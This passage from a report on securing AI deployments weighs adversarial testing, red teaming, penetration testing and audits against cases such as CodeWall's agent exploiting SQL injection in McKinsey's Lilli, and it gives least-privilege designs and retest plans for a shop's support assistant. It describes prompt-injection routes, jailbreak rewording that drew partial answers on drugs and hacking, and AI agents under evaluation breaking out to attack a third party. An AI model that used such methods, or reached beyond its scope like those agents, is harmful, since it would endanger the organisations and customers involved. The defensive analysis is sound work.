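A customer's own audit could have been more useful, because an auditor who listed every outside program with access to Salesforce would have asked what Drift was allowed to read and from where. Cloudflare now recommends this kind of review. The customer's penetration testers couldn't attack Salesloft without its consent, but they could have tried the customer's own Drift token from an unfamiliar address. A red team could have started with the token, exported some records and waited to see whether anyone noticed. Prompting the chatbot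 would not have shown what the token allowed or whether anyone would notice its misuse.

### Lilli and the unprotected field names

In 2026, a break-in used one of the oldest flaws in software to reach an AI system's instructions. The system was Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built to answer its staff's questions from the firm's own research. On 28 February, an AI agent run by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, found a way into Lilli's database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the steps.

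The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests from other programs. Of these, 22 didn't require a login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. The programmers had protected the text of each search against SQL injection, but not the names of the fields. If a request had a field called "topic" containing "steel prices", for example, the software would treat "steel prices" as data but paste "topic" straight into a database command. The agent noticed that field names reappeared in the server's error messages. It sent fifteen rounds of altered requests, learning a little more about the command from each error, until the server returned real data.

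CodeWall says that within two hours the agent had full access to the database, including 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that using the model cost $20. According to CodeWall, the agent could also change the database, which held Lilli's system prompts. An intruder could have rewritten those prompts and altered the advice consultants received, without touching any code.

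McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, points out that both companies could be right, because CodeWall emphasises what the agent could reach, which may be far more than it retrieved. Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no proof of the scale.

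There are other reasons to be cautious about the numbers. CodeWall also counted 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that these were stored separately and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). Price, CodeWall's only employee, was looking for customers. The evidence supports the claim of a serious flaw in a working system, but it doesn't show that anyone read tens of millions of messages.

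Kiledjian calls the case a conventional application security failure on a platform that happens to run AI, and this report classifies it under ordinary software. As with the outdated FFmpeg in Microsoft's video application, testers could have prompted the model for months without finding the flaw. Even accurate test results would have become worthless once an intruder rewrote the system prompts.

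Penetration testing should suit this case well. Trying 200 endpoints without logging in is routine work, although the injection through field names is much easier to miss. ZAP, a widely used free scanner, didn't find the flaw when CodeWall ran it against the same system. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed it for more than two years. McKinsey's statement doesn't mention earlier tests, so the only source for this claim is Price, who sells a competing service. If he is right, penetration testers missed the kind of flaw they look for, as they did at Paradox.

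Someone auditing the code could have found the flaw by checking how the software built its database commands. An audit of controls might have missed the problem. If the auditors had asked who could change the system prompts, McKinsey could have given them an accurate list of authorised staff, but the list wouldn't have included an outsider with access to the database. A red team might have found the same route as CodeWall's agent, and would also have learned whether anyone noticed. Neither company's account mentions McKinsey detecting the agent before CodeWall e-mailed McKinsey on 1 March.

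CodeWall's attack wasn't a penetration test as defined here, because McKinsey hadn't agreed a scope with it. Price argues that McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws counts as permission. Kiledjian doubts that such a policy covers exploring a live database, and is uneasy that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target. AI laboratories reported in 2026 that agents under evaluation had reached outside organisations, in some cases through misconfigured test environments. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) describes an incident in which they did so through a previously unknown vulnerability.

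### Cases against practices

The table gives estimates of whether a test of ordinary scope would have found each failure beforehand. The estimate for the Drift tokens assumes a test by a customer such as Cloudflare, which couldn't inspect Salesloft's systems.

| Case | Kind of failure | Adversarial testing | End-to-end red teaming | Penetration test | Security audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | Configuration and organisation, then ordinary software | Unlikely | Likely | Likely, but the annual tests missed it | Likely for the old account, unlikely for the flaw in the server |
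| EchoLeak | Interaction between parts | Likely to show that the model obeys e-mails, unlikely to show the theft | Possible, with AI specialists and enough time | Possible, if the testers write the model's reply themselves | Unlikely |
| Drift tokens | Configuration and organisation | Unlikely | Possible, if the testers start with a token | Possible, if they try a token from a new address | Likely to show that the token works from anywhere |
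| Lilli | Ordinary software | Unlikely | Possible | Likely for the missing logins, possible for the injection; Price says earlier tests missed both | Possible, mainly by reading the code |

These four cases were chosen to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they can't show how common each kind is. Four cases would be too few even if they were a random sample of all failures in AI deployments. The model played no part in three of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such failures in which it played no part would run from about 19% to 99%.

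These failures are also a biased sample, because all of them became public. Researchers who wanted to publish found three of them, and the fourth affected too many companies to stay secret. When a penetration tester finds an open account and the owner closes it, there is usually no news story, so a collection of published failures makes every practice look less effective than it is. Undetected failures are missing too, and may include thefts by people who deleted the logs.

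A single case can refute a general claim. McHire shows that a deployment can be insecure even if its chatbot resists prompt injection, and that a company with certificates and annual penetration tests can leave old accounts open. It is much harder to show that a different test would have prevented a failure. The nearest thing to a comparison is between Cloudflare and Okta. The same thieves targeted both companies with the same kind of token in the same month, and Okta's limit on network addresses kept them out. This is good evidence for that control, but it doesn't prove that an audit would have persuaded Cloudflare to adopt it.

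## Does a secure deployment need all four practices?

The failures at McHire, Microsoft, Drift and McKinsey are too few to show that a secure deployment needs all four practices, so the claim has to rest on an argument:

1. AI deployments fail in four ways: through the model's behaviour, through ordinary software, through configuration and organisation, and through interactions between parts.
2. No single practice examines all four.
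3. A clean result from one practice is weak evidence about the faults another practice looks for.
4. The loss from a fault that nobody finds can exceed the cost of the test that would have found it.
5. Therefore, a secure deployment needs all four practices.

### What each practice would miss

The failures can be grouped differently. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Accountability covers cases where nobody can work out which part of a system caused a mistake, most of which would fall under configuration and organisation in this report. However many groups are used, the argument requires only that failures differ enough for one method to miss some of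 them.

In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling program without properly reviewing its permissions. The software checks permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker who takes over the scheduling program use account-management functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

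An audit should find the missing review, and a penetration test should find that the software doesn't check permissions again. A red team might find the whole attack route and learn whether anyone noticed them using it. Testers who sent the agent malicious tickets would probably find none of this, because the attack doesn't depend on fooling the model.

Red teaming comes closest to examining all four kinds of failure, since the team may exploit any fault that helps. But it doesn't examine any kind thoroughly, because the team can ignore faults it doesn't need.

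### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the shop's owner thinks there is a 30% chance that a former worker's account is still open. The value of a clean test depends on how likely that test was to find the account. If *p* is the chance of the fault beforehand, *d* is the chance that the test would have found it, and the test raises no false alarms, then

chance that the fault remains after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

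An adversarial test of the model can't find an open account, so *d* is zero and the chance stays at 30%. A penetration test that would find the account 60% of the time reduces the chance to about 15%. An audit that compares the payroll with the list of accounts, and would find the account 95% of the time, reduces the chance to about 2%.

A clean result can also be weak, indirect evidence about the people who run a system. A company that does well in a demanding penetration test is probably careful about other things too, including old accounts. But the owner shouldn't rely on this much, because Paradox had passed audits and paid for annual penetration tests while its old account stayed open.

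### When a test pays for itself

The fourth premise is true, but it doesn't support so general a conclusion. A loss that can exceed the cost of a test may not do so in a particular deployment. Ignoring the cost of repairs, a test pays for itself if

chance of a fault that somebody will exploit × chance that the test finds it × loss > cost of the test

Testing firms typically charge $100 to $300 an hour, so 40 hours of penetration testing costs $4,000 to $12,000. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will exploit a fault this year and a 60% chance that the test would find it, the potential loss would have to exceed about $67,000 to justify a $4,000 test and $200,000 to justify a $12,000 one. If a shop's refund tool can lose at most $500 a day and staff would notice within four days, the shop could lose up to $2,000, and the test would be worth at most $120 for that risk alone.

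The shop's order records could change the answer. If a thief copied 50,000 customers' addresses, the shop might face legal bills and lose business. The customers would also suffer losses that the shop does not have to cover, so an owner who counts only the shop's losses will buy too little testing.

By the same arithmetic, adding a different practice can be worth more than repeating one. If the possible loss is $200,000 and a clean penetration test lowers the 10% chance to about 4%, a second test that would find half of what remains is worth about $4,300. An audit that would find a separate 10% risk half the time is worth $10,000, because the penetration test has barely reduced that risk.

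The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also lets operators consider the cost of implementing a control and their own tolerance for risk. So does the standard based on it, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one above, that a deployment that could cause a large loss needs somebody to answer all four questions in as much depth as the possible loss justifies.

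### Could one team do everything?

One team can have the skills for all four practices, so a broad red team might seem able to include the other three. Microsoft's red team, for example, tests ordinary software as well as models, and in 2021 it worked mainly on application security.

The practices still interfere with one another when a team combines them in a single exercise. Measuring a success rate may take hundreds of e-mails, which could alert the defenders a red team is trying to surprise. A penetration tester who starts with inside information is no longer imitating an outsider. A team that recommended a repair can't audit it independently. Even Microsoft divides the work, with partner teams running the standard safety benchmarks, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues.

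A penetration tester who understands AI could take over much of the adversarial testing. Harguess and Ward describe an AI penetration test as including jailbreaks and prompt injections. In one such test, researchers asked a language model for help with making illegal drugs, laundering money and hacking financial institutions. The model refused some requests but partly answered some of these when the researchers reworded them.

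This objection is largely right about who does the work. A shop that finds someone with both skills can avoid a second contract, though Harguess and Ward say that few practitioners have experience in this field. The contract would still have to require a measured success rate, because the tester might otherwise stop at the first prompt that works. The model may also change a month after the tester leaves, so the shop needs copies of the attack e-mails that its own staff can resend.

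### Are audits only paperwork?

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* notes that organisations have complied fully with a standard and still had poor security. It adds that a dogmatic focus on compliance can make security worse, especially when the two share a budget. A shop with $8,000 might spend it all on a certificate and have nothing left to pay a developer to repair the refund tool.

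Some audits deserve this criticism. An auditor who asks only whether the shop has a policy on old accounts will learn little about the accounts. The audit of the support assistant was useful because the auditor compared lists, reconstructed a refund and checked the evidence behind a repair. AI agents create more work of this kind. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to keep a register of approved agents, each with its own identity, and to compare the register periodically with the agents that are running.

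Records can mislead a careful auditor too. In another of the agency's examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with excessive permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate, and an auditor who read only the logs might find every approval in order. A penetration tester could reveal the problem by trying to approve a payment through the minor tool.

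The objection is a good reason for a small firm not to buy a certificate no customer has asked for, but it doesn't apply to spending an afternoon comparing the payroll with the list of open accounts.

### Design for a model that may write anything

Another objection is that testing can't replace secure design. If the assistant can't do serious harm, the shop has less need to know how often someone can fool it. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program should have only the permissions it needs.

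The rule that lets penetration testers bypass the model also applies to designers. They should assume that a model given untrusted input may write anything, including any private information it has received. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who state the rule, cite theoretical work showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any text the model has some chance of producing. Training can make such prompts harder to find but can't rule them out.

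The theoretical result doesn't show that a fraudster could find the prompt or fit it in an e-mail. The rule is a cautious design assumption, not a prediction that the model will obey every attacker. A design based on it stays safe when somebody discovers a better attack or the AI company supplies a weaker model.

To apply the rule, the owner first asks who can write each piece of text that the model reads. Customers write the e-mails, the product reviews and the delivery notes in the order records, so even the shop's own database contains untrusted text. One untrusted passage is enough to make the model's whole output untrusted. The owner then imagines the worst request the model could make to each tool and looks for a limit that ordinary software can enforce.

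| Tool | Worst request | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | Fetch every customer's orders | The software fetches only orders that belong to the sender's account |
| Send a reply | Send a customer's details to a stranger | Replies go only to the address on that account |
| Pay a refund | Pay a large sum to a new card | The tool pays only the original card, never more than the price, and at most ten times a day |
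| Delete an account | Delete them all | The shop removes the tool, because the assistant doesn't need it |

The limit on replies matters because anyone can forge the sender's address on an e-mail. If a stranger forges a customer's address, the assistant may look up the customer's order, but the reply will go to the customer, not the stranger.

*When AI agents interact*, guidance from the Australian government's National AI Centre, similarly advises organisations whose agents deal with anonymous people to assume that somebody might attack or manipulate the agent, and to limit what it can access inside the organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. For example, the shop could replace most refund e-mails with a form on its website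 and check each claim with ordinary software.

The objection is right about priorities. An owner with one day for security work should use it to limit the refund tool, not to measure how often the model obeys a fraudster. But the limits also need testing, because they can fail as the permissions did in the support-ticket example, and somebody has to check a few months later that they are still in place.

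Adversarial testing also remains useful where ordinary software can't enforce a limit. A reply to the right customer can still contain insults, a false promise or a link to a fraudulent website. Fraudsters can also stay within the refund limits while claiming for kettles that arrived in perfect condition. The owner needs to know how often the model would fail in these ways, and the test results help in choosing between two models.

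### Firms that can't afford four exercises

A small shop that rents its model can't pay for all four practices: a simulated attack by a professional team, a penetration test, a study of its model and an independent audit. The April 2024 joint guidance from the NSA and its partners doesn't apply to organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. It's unclear whether this exempts the shop, which rents its model but builds the assistant around it. Under the UK government's code, even an organisation that uses only outside AI components is likely to be a "system operator", so the relevant parts of the code apply to it.

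The shop can get some help from its suppliers. The code and the ETSI standard recommend that developers share their test findings with operators. Under both, developers are also expected to support the operators' own tests. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) has an appendix of security questions for AI vendors, which the owner could use instead of writing new ones. But a supplier can't test the shop's refund tool or find out who at the shop can edit the system prompt.

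The owner can answer much of the rest with a few days of work. The bookkeeper could compare accounts with the payroll, a developer could send 20 forbidden requests to the refund tool, and a friend with an unfamiliar voice could call the support desk. These checks wouldn't satisfy a bank's supervisor, and a developer who tests his own tool may miss the same things he missed when building it. But the checks could still catch the faults that let the red team take $500.

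If even this is too much, the owner can limit what the assistant can do. An assistant that only drafts replies and refunds for a person to approve needs less testing, provided the person reads them. The shop can check whether staff read the drafts by adding ten bad ones to the queue and counting how many they send.

### What governments and standards bodies ask for

The main official texts differ in which practices they name and whom they cover.

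| Text | Testing it calls for | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, April 2024 | Adversarial testing after changes to the model; audits and penetration tests by outside experts once the system is ready to deploy | Organisations that run an AI system somebody else developed | Advice |
| UK government, January 2025 | Security testing before release and before deployment, preferably by independent testers | Developers and operators | Voluntary code |
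| ETSI, December 2025 | Much the same as the UK code | Developers and operators | European standard |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Auditing, adversarial testing, penetration tests and red-team exercises | Organisations that build or run AI agents | Advice |
| EU AI Act | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models; testing of high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that supply them | Law |

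The 2026 guidance on agents is the only one of these texts that clearly recommends all four. It recommends regular security assessments, "including penetration testing and red team exercises specifically targeting agentic behaviours". However, its red teaming advice for developers covers loopholes, unexpected abilities and simulations of several agents, which is closer to adversarial testing than to an unannounced attack on an organisation. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended regular red teaming, adversarial testing and security assessments.

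The UK code and the ETSI standard require anyone who follows them to test before deployment, but only recommend independent testers. Their provisions on testing don't mention penetration tests or red teams, so an operator whose only testing was sending prompts to its model might claim to have met the requirement. The standard's other provisions make that claim harder to defend, because they require an inventory, secure access and a review of the system's permissions.

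All six agencies behind the 2026 guidance had also contributed to the 2024 guidance, and the European standard grew out of the UK code, so these texts aren't five independent judgements that combining practices works. None of them reports an experiment comparing organisations that use all four practices with organisations that use fewer, so their agreement shows only what experienced officials consider sensible.

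The Australian Signals Directorate also calls traditional component-level analysis insufficient for agents, because risks often come from interactions between components. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts start with the losses people want to avoid, then look for commands between parts of the system that could cause those losses. At the shop, an analyst might notice that the refund tool accepts a request without checking whether a customer or a planted review prompted it. Analysts can do this work on paper before anyone writes the software.

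NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes a plan for "overlays", which adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI, including autonomous agents. The catalogue already includes penetration testing, so an overlay could specify how to penetration-test an AI system. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST has also asked the public how to secure agents, including how to test them, red-team them and manage changes, with answers due by 9 March 2026. ExecutiveGov lists research on agents' security and identity among the priorities of a related standards initiative. Neither the request nor the initiative requires the shop to do anything.

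The EU AI Act's most explicit requirement for adversarial testing applies to companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can choose to show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. With some exceptions, the code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own tests.

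The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Once these rules take effect, providers must test such systems before selling them, and Article 15 requires the systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. A hiring chatbot like McHire's might well count as high-risk, but an assistant that refunds kettles probably wouldn't. ETSI notes that an operator can also count as a provider under the Act if it changes a system, so a company that adapts a rented product may have some of the provider's duties itself.

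### An order of work for the support assistant

The shop will get more from each practice if the results of the earlier ones are available. One reasonable order is:

1. The owner lists the assistant's inputs, tools, accounts and suppliers, writes down the worst request for each tool, and removes any permission the assistant doesn't need. The list becomes the scope of the later tests.
2. Someone who doesn't manage the accounts compares them with the payroll and compares the tools' permissions with the list. The shop closes whatever shouldn't be open.
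3. Penetration testers attack the logins, the separation between customers and the limits on the tools. They tell the adversarial testers which limits held.
4. Adversarial testers send malicious e-mails through a copy of the whole assistant, concentrating on harm that the limits don't prevent. The red team gets the e-mails that worked, and the shop keeps them for later.
5. After launch, a red team pursues one attacker's goal without warning the staff. The auditor gets its record of which alerts appeared and when somebody read them.
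6. After several months, an independent auditor checks whether the repairs are still in place and whether staff covered the other weekends. The findings go back into the owner's list.

Harguess and Ward also put a broad search for known weaknesses first, then penetration testing, then a red team. Fixing basic problems first gives the more advanced testers a cleaner starting point. The shop would waste a red team's fee if the team got in quickly by guessing the administrator's password. A call to the support desk costs so little that the shop can make it at any stage.

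How much of each practice the shop needs depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. The amounts in the table are a judgement, since none of the official texts gives numbers for a shop like this one.

| What the assistant may do | Audit | Penetration test | Adversarial testing | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies and refunds for staff to approve | Staff compare accounts and permissions every quarter | A scan, with repairs | A set of known attack e-mails | One call to the support desk and ten bad drafts |
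| Send replies and pay small refunds to the original card | An outsider repeats the comparison once a year | A few days on logins, customers' data and the refund tool | 300 e-mails, then two days of new attacks | A planted review and a call, both unannounced |
| Change accounts or pay large sums to new cards | An independent audit of at least six months of records | A full test by outsiders before launch and every year | Thousands of e-mails and attackers who adapt | A full exercise based on a real kind of attacker |

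The shop could start in the top row and move down as the results justify it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this approach, with an agent's access and independence expanded in stages and reduced after failures. It also insists that people, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

### When to test again

The NSA and its partners call for a full evaluation, including security tests, before an organisation starts using a new version of a model. The ETSI standard requires operators to reconsider threats whenever somebody adds or changes a setting, and advises developers to treat a major update as a new model that needs new security tests. Repeating all four practices after every small change would cost too much, so the shop should work out which earlier results each change has undermined.

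| Change | What the shop no longer knows | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model, system prompt or filter | How often attacks succeed | Send the saved e-mails and a new sample through the whole assistant, then spend a few hours on new attacks |
| New tool or wider permission | The worst thing the model could cause | Write down the worst request, send it to the tool and review the permissions |
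| New data source | Who can plant text, and what private data the model sees | Plant harmless instructions in the source and try to reach another customer's data |
| New supplier or connection | What a stolen key would open | Try the key from an unfamiliar address and list what it can read |
| New staff or a new rota | Whether anyone would notice an attack | Trigger an alert on a Friday night |
| A newly published attack | Whether earlier clean results still mean much | Try the attack |

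A new tool can make a harmless weakness serious. Suppose the model sometimes follows instructions in product reviews, but the shop has accepted this because the refund tool can only send money back to the card used for the purchase. If a developer then gives the assistant a tool for issuing gift vouchers, the same instructions could make it issue vouchers that anyone can spend. The model hasn't changed, so a shop that retests only when its AI company releases a new version would miss this.

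The last row of the table applies even when nothing at the shop has changed. The owner therefore needs both a list of changes and someone to follow security news, perhaps for an hour a month.

A retest before the switch is much more useful than one after it. The ETSI standard recommends that developers offer operators early access to new models and let them choose between versions. If the new model does badly, the shop can keep the old one while it adds a filter or tightens a limit. The NSA and its partners also advise organisations to prepare a quick way to return to the last version that worked properly. A shop that rents its model can return to an old version only if the AI company keeps it available, so the owner should check the contract before relying on this option.

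### Who pays for repairs

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team's task at Microsoft is only to identify risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. This gives each finding to people who know the product and can change it, but it works only if they have time and money set aside. An organization that spends its whole security budget on testers will have no money left to fix the faults they find.

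The shop should pay for faults in the parts it controls, such as its refund tool, accounts and weekend rota. The AI company should pay for flaws in its own service. The ETSI standard requires developers to provide security updates where possible and, when they can't remove a threat, to tell operators so that they can plan for it. Developers usually can't remove the threat of prompt injection, so in practice the shop will have to pay for a limit on its refund tool because of a weakness in a model it didn't build and can't repair.

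The owner may reasonably decide not to fix a fault that could cost the shop $50 a year if the repair costs $3,000. The owner should record who made the decision, what they assumed about the possible loss, and which changes would mean reconsidering it. Otherwise, a developer who later adds gift vouchers may not know that the shop tolerated the model's weakness only because refunds were limited.
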